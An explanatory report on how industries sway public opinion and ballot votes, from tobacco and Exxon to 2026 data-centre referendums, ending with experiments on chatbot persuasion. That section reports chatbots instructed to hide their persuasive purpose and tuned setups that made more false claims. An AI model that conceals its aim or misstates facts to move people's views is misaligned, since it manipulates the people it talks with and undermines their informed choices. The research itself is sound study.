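Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if its warming trend matched the observed one within the margin of error. Of the 16 projections, 10 (63%) were accurate. Several came from the same graph and differed only in how much carbon dioxide they assumed. If each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate. Both figures become 75% after adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual levels of carbon dioxide. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 academic and government projections from the same era.

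The company's public statements gave a different impression:

| Subject | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| When human-caused warming would become detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (reports from 1979 to 1985) | Uncertainty still limited any judgement of the human role (2004) |
| Effect of 600 rather than 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide | About 1.3°C more warming (1982) | "We do not really know" (chief executive, 2015) |
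| The chance of a new ice age | Carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years (1977) | People in the 1970s "were concerned about global cooling" (2001) |

In an internal memo from 1988, Exxon set out to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Its scientists were about as uncertain as their academic colleagues, but their range of estimates did not include zero warming.

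Five of the 12 documents were papers in scientific publications, so the company did not keep all its findings secret. But few voters would ever read those papers, while its chief executives spoke on television and its advertisements ran in *The New York Times*. A projection with wide error bars also passes the accuracy test more easily, and nobody in 1982 could be sure which projections would prove right. ExxonMobil denies misleading the public, and two of the study's three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. The projections and the statements are both on record, so the contrast between them does not depend on the researchers' judgement. But the study does not measure whether the statements changed anyone's opinion or delayed any law.

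### Would action have come late anyway?

Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that tobacco control might have been slow even without the campaign. Smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* lists Presidents Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Johnson as smokers.

The polls give this argument some support. Between 1954 and 1972, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused lung cancer rose from 39% to 71%, while the share who smoked hardly changed. If doubt had been the main reason people kept smoking, more of them should have quit as it faded. Addiction better explains why many continued. In 1999, 72% of smokers told Gallup that they were addicted and 76% that they would like to stop, while only 13% said they would start smoking if they could live their lives over. Most of them had started by the age of 18, however,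 and doubt may have mattered more to a teenager deciding whether to start than to an adult trying to stop.

Governments also hesitated for reasons other than doubt about the science. *Medicine and the Public* describes how British officials recommended only a modest increase in health education after the Surgeon General's report. They objected to stronger measures partly because they thought these would bear more heavily on the poor. Lord Hailsham, a minister who disagreed, warned that the government's limited campaign was failing. Britain did ban cigarette advertising on television the following year.

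In the United States, tobacco lobbyists shaped the laws directly. Congress required warning labels on cigarette packets in 1965, but the same law barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. *Compromise or Capitulation?* judges that the companies won in the long run, partly because the labels later helped them defend themselves in court. According to Landman and Glantz (2009), tactics that Philip Morris designed delayed a federal assessment of secondhand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) says that, to avoid compulsory rules, companies promoted voluntary agreements they knew were ineffective. None of this required the public to believe anything false, and neither do some other methods open to an industry, such as faking public comments to a regulator. But tobacco companies did have to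 persuade voters when a tobacco tax was on the ballot in California.

Lobbying and doubt are hard to separate because each made the other more useful. Legislators who wanted to vote with the tobacco companies could cite unsettled science as a respectable reason. Smoking went into a long decline only after 1972, and Blizzard suggests that restrictions on advertising and on smoking in public places contributed more to the decline than health education did. Such restrictions are easier to pass once most people accept that smoking kills, so public belief could matter even if it didn't make anyone quit. The campaign probably delayed laws more than it kept individual smokers from quitting, although no study has measured how much of the delay it caused.

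The case that other causes delayed action is even stronger for climate change. Replacing fossil fuels costs money now, while much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Governments that fully accept the science have moved slowly too, and a better-informed public would have faced the same costs. For tobacco, the long delay after most people accepted the harm needs explaining. By March 1964, 62% of Americans believed that cigarettes caused lung cancer, but cigarette advertisements stayed on television for almost seven more years.

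## What happens when voters decide directly on a technology or an industry?

In June 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 29, which would have added a dollar to the tax on a packet of cigarettes, mainly to pay for medical research. In March, a Public Policy Institute of California poll had found 67% of likely voters in favour. The tobacco companies, which had spent decades casting doubt on the harms of smoking, then paid for most of a campaign against it that cost about $47 million, while supporters spent about $12 million. Support fell to 53% by May, and the measure lost by about 24,000 votes out of more than five million.

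The companies' advertisements warned that the tax would create a new bureaucracy and that the money could leave the state; they did not defend smoking. Some newspapers that favoured higher tobacco taxes raised similar objections. The tax would have passed if 12,000 people, or about one voter in 400, had switched sides, so the campaign probably decided the result. Four years later, in 2016, the companies spent about $70 million, roughly twice as much as their opponents, but 64% of voters approved a tax of two dollars.

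### Campaigns to defeat a proposal

Proposition 37, on the Californian ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on most genetically modified food. In a University of Southern California poll that September, 61% of voters were in favour and 25% against. Food and biotechnology companies spent about $46 million to defeat it, five times as much as its supporters spent. By late October, support in the same poll had fallen to 44% and opposition had risen to 42%. The measure failed, with 48.6% voting yes.

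Supporters said that people had a right to know what they were eating. Opponents mostly criticized the measure's text rather than that principle. They correctly pointed out that it exempted restaurant meals, alcohol and meat from animals raised on modified feed, and that it let people sue food companies without showing they had been harmed. Their claim that labels would cost a typical family up to $400 a year was much weaker. It came from a study they had commissioned, which assumed that manufacturers would replace modified ingredients instead of labelling them.

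It is hard to say whether the result went against voters' interests. Most scientific bodies considered the modified foods on sale as safe as other foods, so the lack of labels did little or no measurable harm. But anyone who would have voted yes if not for the $400 claim had reason to feel cheated.

Washington voted on a similar measure in 2013, and 51.1% rejected it. The state's courts later fined the Grocery Manufacturers Association $18 million for hiding which companies funded its campaign against the measure. Oregon's version lost by 837 votes in 2014. Supporters of labelling did better with legislators. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and two years later Congress replaced state rules with a national one that let companies put the information behind a scannable code.

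In November 2023, nearly 70% of Maine voters rejected Question 3, which would have created a public company to buy out the state's two big private electric utilities. Supporters complained of poor service and of profits leaving the state. Opponents said the purchase could cost $13.5 billion and take years of litigation. The utilities' parent companies spent about $40 million against the measure, while supporters spent about $1 million.

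The spending was more lopsided than in California, but the case that it decided the result is weaker. A fifth of Maine's voters would have had to switch sides to reverse the result. In the experiments on ballot measures that Kalla and Broockman collected, contact from a campaign moved the vote by about three points on average. Months of nearly unanswered advertising might do more, but probably not six times as much. The governor, a Democrat, also opposed the measure, which gave her party's voters a cue to reject it.

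### Why early support fades

Persuasion can cause support to fall from 61% to below half, but the fall alone does not prove that it did, as polls on Oregon's labelling measure show. SurveyUSA asked about 560 people each time, with a margin of error of about four points.

| 2014 | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| Early August | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Late September | 53% | 21% | 26% |
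| Mid-October | 44% | 37% | 19% |
| Late October | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| Result | 49.97% | 50.03% | |

The share voting yes in November was almost the same as the share who had said yes in June. If everyone undecided in June had later voted no, the measure would have passed by only about 51% to 49%, so opposition could have grown almost to its final level without any supporters changing sides. The October polls suggest that some supporters wavered, and opponents spent more than twice as much as supporters, so the opposition campaign may well have decided such a close vote. Still, most of the growth in opposition probably came from people who had been undecided.

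Early support is also easy to express. When a pollster asks in June whether food should carry labels, few people can think of a reason to say no, because nobody has yet campaigned against the idea. In Zaller's terms, almost every consideration that comes to mind is favourable. By October, voters are judging a particular law with exemptions, costs and enforcement rules, and some learn of a real flaw that would have changed their minds however they had heard about it. Polls cannot distinguish those voters from others frightened by a false cost estimate. To do that, researchers would need to know which claims voters believed and how they would have voted without the false ones.

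### Campaigns to pass a proposal

In June 2010 Californians voted on Proposition 16, which would have required local governments to win a two-thirds vote before starting or expanding a public electricity service. The utility PG&E spent about $46 million supporting it, and opponents spent little more than $100,000. PG&E presented the measure as a taxpayer's right to vote. Opponents said PG&E was a monopoly trying to protect itself from competition, and most of the state's big newspapers agreed. Nearly 53% of voters rejected the measure, and opposition was strongest where PG&E supplied the electricity. Voters there knew the company from their bills and had reason to ask why it was paying for the campaign. Local public electricity programmes then spread across much of the state.

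In November 1978 Austria's government asked voters whether to open a nuclear plant that it had already built at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. The government, the trade union federation and industry campaigned for opening it, with far more money than the citizens' groups on the other side. Most observers expected them to win, but 50.5% voted no, a majority of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. Parliament outlawed nuclear power the following month, and the plant never produced any electricity. The vote was also partly about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Conservatives who had no objection to nuclear power could therefore vote no to try to get rid of him. He stayed in office and won a larger majority in an election six months later.

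Uber, Lyft and other app companies had more success with Proposition 22, a California ballot measure, in November 2020. A 2019 state law would have made many of their drivers employees, with rights such as a minimum wage and unemployment insurance. The measure kept them as independent contractors with a smaller set of benefits. The companies spent about $205 million, ten times as much as the unions that led the opposition spent. In September a poll by the University of California, Berkeley, found 39% in favour, 36% against and a quarter undecided. In November 58.6% voted yes. A judge struck the measure down in 2021, but the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

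Proposition 22 shows that money can help pass a law that favors an industry, but in practice the companies were defending the status quo. They had never treated their drivers as employees, and they warned that doing so would raise fares and make rides scarce. Cautious customers who wanted the service to stay the same therefore had to vote yes.

A ballot measure can fail even with majority support. In Florida in 2024, nearly 56% voted to legalise recreational marijuana, but the state requires 60% for a constitutional amendment. The medical marijuana company Trulieve had given almost $145 million of the campaign's $153 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *American voters cast ballots on more than 140 measures*.

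### Does money block more easily than it passes?

The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber examined 168 ballot measures in eight American states in *The Populist Paradox* (1999). She found that businesses and trade associations could often defeat proposals but had much less success in passing their own. Measures backed mainly by citizens' groups passed more often than those backed by economic interests. Other researchers had also found that spending against a measure was associated with its defeat, while spending in favour seemed to achieve little.

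A serious weakness of these comparisons is that campaigns decide how much to spend after seeing how they are doing. Suppose that every $1 million buys one percentage point. Supporters of a measure polling at 70% spend nothing and win. Supporters of another polling at 42% spend $6 million and lose with 48%. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that spending in favour is useless or harmful, although the spending added six points to the second measure's vote.

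Thomas Stratmann dealt with part of this problem in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006). He compared areas of California that received different amounts of television advertising about the same measure. The measure's general popularity therefore could not explain the differences between these areas. He found that supporters' advertisements were at least as effective as opponents'. Campaigns may still have advertised most where they expected voters to respond, which would distort the estimate.

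*Financing Direct Democracy*, by de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011), used California ballot measures from 1976 to 2004 and a statistical method meant to isolate spending differences unrelated to a measure's prospects. It found strong effects from spending on both sides, and early polls on some of the measures suggested the same. The method works only if the factors it uses to predict spending do not influence votes in some other way, which nobody can fully check.

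Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton ran an experiment in Oregon in 2008. A political committee mailed voters a guide recommending how to vote on the statewide measures, and the researchers randomly chose which precincts received it. The experiment covered about 18% of the state's households. The guide increased support for the measures it recommended and reduced support for those it opposed, by changing how people voted rather than whether they voted. Rogers and Middleton estimate that two measures would have passed without the campaign against them. The experiment is the best evidence that campaigns can change ballot results, though it comes from one organisation's mailing in one election.

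There is good evidence that money changes votes on ballot measures, but only weak evidence that a dollar changes more votes against a measure than for it. Blocking a measure may still be easier than passing one, because opponents usually start with advantages unrelated to the power of advertising. Uncertain voters can keep the status quo by voting no. Opponents need only one clause that worries people, whereas supporters have to defend every clause, and different voters can reject a measure for different reasons. Industries may also lose their own measures because their proposals are unpopular. Attempts to block measures fail too, as the tobacco companies' did in California in 2016. Californians also upheld a ban on plastic shopping bags that year and rejected a rival measure from the bag manufacturers.

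California's November 2026 ballot included both kinds of campaign. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets, mainly to pay for health care. By 26 October its supporters had raised $33.2 million and its opponents $140.5 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot Measure Campaigns Nationwide Raise More than $1.2 Billion in 2026* (2026). The opponents also paid for two measures designed to cancel the tax if it passed. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) reports that support for the tax faded before voters rejected it. Voters approved one of the countermeasures, which its backers presented as protecting everybody's savings, and rejected the other, so the opponents' spending had mixed results in passing measures. Some unions and politicians on the left also opposed the tax, so its defeat can't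 be credited to that spending alone.

The campaign also affected a measure it had not targeted. Proposition 3, which made an existing income tax on high earners permanent, had little organised opposition, but its support dropped as voters watched advertisements against the billionaire tax. The measure passed, though a union leader told the Los Angeles Times that labour groups had to spend $80 million to save it.

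Money has a more certain influence on which questions reach the ballot. Ballotpedia counts a record $193.4 million spent in 2026 on collecting signatures to qualify initiatives. In California, donors spent nearly $179 million on proposals that their sponsors withdrew before election day. A group that can afford to qualify a measure can use the threat of a vote to bargain with legislators, even if it would lose.

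### Votes on data centres in 2026

The first large set of votes on any part of the AI industry concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, a small city in Wisconsin, approved limits on future projects by about two to one (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Voters in Monterey Park, California, then passed a citywide ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362. Only another public vote can lift the ban (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

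On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 restrictions, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses, and defeated 13 proposals that favoured data centres. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory, so the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), that all ten states voted for bans, overstates the results.

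The margins were large. In Ohio, which had about half the measures, unofficial results showed 79% for a ban on large facilities in Sunbury, 80% for one in Trenton and 87% for financial and other conditions in Perry, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). An October poll had found 57% of Ohio adults in favour of legal restrictions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Many of the measures were on the ballot because residents had organised against a nearby project, so the towns that voted were probably more hostile than the state as a whole, and the higher percentages are not evidence that support grew during the campaign.

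Companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to the group Data Center Resistance, cited in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The group is a party to the dispute, so its ratio should be checked against campaign filings before anyone relies on it. If it is roughly right, a great deal of money failed to block dozens of measures. But voters also heard many messages against data centres, because candidates had taken up the issue. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) cites an estimate from the tracking firm AdImpact of about $173 million in election advertising about data centres, almost all of it negative. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) gives a lower figure of up to $40 million for candidates' advertisements. On either figure, people heard far more criticism of data centres than the local groups' budgets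 suggest.

Voters could also connect a data centre with things they already cared about, such as electricity bills, noise, water and farmland. It is harder for a company to convince people that a new building will not raise their bills than to raise doubts about an unfamiliar tax or label, because they have to trust the company about their own money. These concerns also make the votes weaker evidence of what people think about AI. People who reject a data centre because of its electricity use may have no view on how governments should control the systems running inside it.

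Harwood, North Dakota, was the only town to side with developers in November. Its voters rejected a stricter review of large industrial projects by 325 to 105. The review would not have applied to the large data centre already being built there (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor and the chamber of commerce urged a no vote. A councillor said the developer might have tried to take its site, and its taxes, out of the town (The Straits Times, *US midterms*). The measure's organiser, who paid for his campaign himself, complained that even he would have voted no to the wording on the ballot.

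On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, let their local government issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). By mid-November, 46 of the year's 47 votes on data centre measures had gone in favour of limits (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Clarksville's two measures bring the count to 46 out of 49. In both Harwood and Clarksville, the building was going ahead, so a vote against the developer could have cost the town money without keeping the data centre out.

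A vote against a project does not necessarily stop it. State law often protects developments that already have approval, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The article adds that existing data centres may gain because new limits shield them from competition. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments. In Maine, 59% of voters backed a measure to stop a power line in 2021, even though the line's defenders had spent more than its opponents. In 2023, however, a jury found that the developer had already acquired the right to finish the line.

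The regional director of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade association, says in WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) that the group hopes to persuade Ohio communities to remove their bans. Opponents in the state are collecting signatures to add a ban on large data centres to the state constitution. Where a ban is in force, the companies can no longer win by defending the status quo. In Monterey Park, they would have to persuade a majority to vote yes.

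## Is conversational AI more persuasive than people and advertisements?

Talking to voters one at a time has always cost campaigns more than addressing them all at once, because a canvasser needs several minutes for each person. A company defending its product therefore mostly buys advertisements that make the same case to everyone. Conversational AI, a language model that exchanges messages with a person, can hold separate written conversations with a million people and answer each person's objections. If these conversations are much more persuasive than advertisements, the small effects of past campaigns are a poor guide to the effects of future ones.

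Early research suggested that conversational AI would not be more persuasive than people or advertisements. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments and found AI and human communicators about equally good at changing attitudes. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were no more persuasive than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear gain from conversation either. Larger experiments have since confirmed that tailoring adds little, but they contradict the result on conversation.

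### Conversation against a fixed message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults, using 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

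Other participants read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of talking to it. The messages moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. The conversation's advantage was 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Giving a model personal information about the listener, such as age, party and reasons for an opinion, made it 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than one point. Using ten times as much computing power to build a model added about 1.6 points. Later training had a larger effect, as two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

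The researchers also trained a model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and used it to choose the chatbot's next message. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's permission or its most advanced system.

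### Elections and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences in real votes. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

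| Vote | Gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2.9 |
| Canadian election, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts measure on psychedelics, people without strong views | 22.7 |

These gaps are between people whom two chatbots pulled in opposite directions, so if the Harris and Trump chatbots worked equally well, each moved its users by only about a point and a half. One of the researchers, David Rand, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though bigger than that of advertisements. Stated votes moved by similar amounts. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to her chatbot, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to his. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about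 a third of the American effect remained a month later.

The Massachusetts experiment was much smaller, with about 500 people. Among the 99 who strongly opposed legalisation, those who talked to a chatbot that argued for the measure ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those who talked to a control chatbot, with a confidence interval from 6 to 24.

The pattern resembles Kalla and Broockman's finding that ordinary campaigning barely moved votes in general elections but did move them on ballot measures. The experiments used different samples and models, so the comparison is rough, but the effect in a referendum on an unfamiliar technology would probably be larger than the American result of 2.9 points.

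### Against advertisements

Kalla has since compared chatbots directly with a campaign advertisement, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). In August 2025, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges, while others discussed the question with one of four chatbots. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points. All four chatbots raised it by more, with an average of 20.3 points.

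On a second issue, opposition to a $15 minimum wage, the chatbots gained 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video advertisement. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, and the researchers had to estimate its effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two samples.

The comparison was also uneven in length. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. An advertiser who could hold people's attention for that long might be more persuasive too.

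A gain of 13.5 points from one short video is far more than advertisements achieve outside surveys. The artificial conditions of a survey also increased the chatbots' effect, so the ratio between the two effects, about 1.5 to 1, is probably a better guide to real campaigns than the size of either. Campaign contact moves votes on ballot measures by about three points on average. If chatbots were 1.5 times as effective, they would move votes by about 4.5 points. That would be a substantial improvement, but much less than the chatbots' 20 points in the survey, and nobody has shown that the ratio holds outside a survey.

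According to Smithsonian magazine, the psychologist Sacha Altay, who was not involved in the 2025 experiments, compared their effects with those of experts talking to people one on one. Later experiments tested chatbots against such experts.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned bonuses based on their performance relative to the AI. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Finally, they held a tournament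 among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete.

Each persuader exchanged text messages with strangers about one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell the strangers whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

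| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 people in the debating and public groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

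Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed did close the gap with the coached debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

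The result suggests that the AI was no more persuasive per word than the debaters and won by writing more. Part of its lead may therefore come from how slowly people type. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at about 150. The experiment also stopped them from pasting in prepared answers, which a professional texting team would use. A debater or canvasser might come much closer to matching the AI in a spoken conversation, or with a listener who already knew and trusted them.

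### Why more claims persuade

Across the conditions in the debater experiments, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned chatbots one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. When Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts, the gap between opposing chatbots shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

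Zaller's account of opinion explains why claims might have this effect, and why each additional one might add less. Suppose a voter holds five considerations for a proposal and five against, so she has a 50% chance of supporting it when someone asks. If she accepts 12 new claims in favour, the chance rises by 27 points to 17 in 22, or 77%. If she accepts another 25, it rises by only 12 more points, to 42 in 47, or 89%.

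A longer list may also be more persuasive because it is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or the listener may mistake the length of the list for a sign that the case is strong. A well-informed advocate can find 37 facts for either side of most questions, so the number of facts a chatbot chooses to present is weak evidence for its case.

Chen and colleagues, however, found no overall benefit from the same instruction to supply facts. It slightly helped some models but cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

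### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the changes that made them more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

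The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to make facts up made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many factual claims probably runs out of true ones and adds false ones. If so, a chatbot with many true claims to draw on could persuade just as well. Some models in the later debater experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders.

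In those experiments, whether a listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Errors may also be more common on one political side. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), although they were instructed to stick to facts.

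An accurate chatbot would still influence people, because it can choose only the facts that help its sponsor, as the tobacco companies often did, and present them faster than anyone can answer.

### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, and a changed opinion does not always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and child poverty. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

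In the first of two experiments, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. The second experiment tested eight strategies for prompting action, which raised the share by an average of 19.7 points. The most effective strategy let the chatbot combine all the others and raised it by 23.7 points. Supplying facts about the issue, which had worked so well on opinions, was the least effective, raising it by 16.2 points.

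The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, the data cannot rule out a moderate correlation. But opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

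Persuading people is different from mobilising those who already agree. A company that cannot win a majority might still use chatbots to get its existing sympathisers to write to a regulator or turn out for a local vote, where small numbers matter. Experiments that measure only opinions would miss this effect, and their results would be a poor guide to producing it.

The last of the debater and canvasser experiments measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation with either the AI or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

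Giving away part of a bonus they had just received and typing an email address were both much easier for people than changing a vote, paying a monthly subscription or going to a public meeting. Fundraising canvassers also normally work face to face, so the experiment tested them outside their usual setting.

### What survives outside a survey

All of these experiments paid people for their attention. A voter at home can ignore a chatbot's message, leave after one reply or never open the conversation. The effect on a whole population is roughly the effect of one conversation, times the share of people who have one, times the share of the effect that remains when they vote.

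The share of the effect that lasts depends on when it is measured. About 40% remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people who had talked to their debaters, canvassers or AI, most of them about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a follow-up four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

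For a conversation that moves opinion by 10 points, the average change across the population would be:

| Share of people who have the conversation | After one month (40% left) | After about ten months (14% left) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 points | 0.03 points |
| 20% | 0.8 points | 0.28 points |
| Everyone | 4 points | 1.4 points |

If a one-point change in opinion produced a one-point change in vote share, an effect of 0.08 points would have reversed Oregon's 2014 vote on food labelling, but not California's 2012 vote on the tobacco tax. An effect of 0.8 points would have reversed both. Neither effect would have come close to reversing Maine's vote on its electric utilities.

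The supposition may overstate the number of changed votes, because a ten-point shift on a 100-point scale changes a vote only if it moves someone past the middle. A person who goes from 20 to 30 still votes no. But the calculation counts only one conversation. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every week may not lose the effect between conversations, just as Fox News kept its influence on towns where it stayed on the air. The experiments have not yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

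Campaigns also have to pay to reach voters. In *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies* (2026), Chen, Kalla and colleagues applied Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. They estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaigning. But they judged that ordinary methods were much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more advertisements but cannot easily get more people to talk to a chatbot. Even so, some campaigns were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters by 2026.

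People might also be more resistant if they knew what the chatbot was for. Nature Asia states that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the supplement by Lin and colleagues, participants in the American experiment were told beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", and the researchers revealed its instructions only afterwards. The chatbots in the petition experiments were instructed to conceal their purpose. Much of the evidence therefore comes from chatbots that did not disclose that they were trying to persuade people.

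Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive. But such a label doesn't tell readers who paid for the message. If a chatbot began by naming the company behind it, people might be as suspicious of it as PG&E's own customers were of the company's ballot measure.

Each participant in these experiments heard from only one side, so the results show how persuasive a chatbot is when its arguments go unanswered. In real campaigns, both sides can use chatbots. A voter who talked to both the Harris and Trump chatbots might well have kept her original views. Equal access to chatbots would weaken the advantage of the richer campaign, and might help small groups that could never afford canvassers. It would also give power to whoever supplies the chatbots, since a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for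 and how well.

### Will elections change much?

Felix Simon, a communication researcher at Oxford, thinks the effect of AI on elections will stay small. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written with Altay, he argues that producing persuasive material was never the main obstacle to swaying voters. Voters have little attention for politics, rely on sources they already trust, and choose largely by party loyalty and their own circumstances. Cheaper or better messages do not change any of this. Altay's remark that chatbots persuade like experts is consistent with this view, because it concerns people who are already talking to a chatbot.

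But people now start these conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2026) surveyed the British public about the week before the 2024 general election and found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote. That is closer to the 20% in the calculation above than to the 2%, and no campaign had to pay for these conversations.

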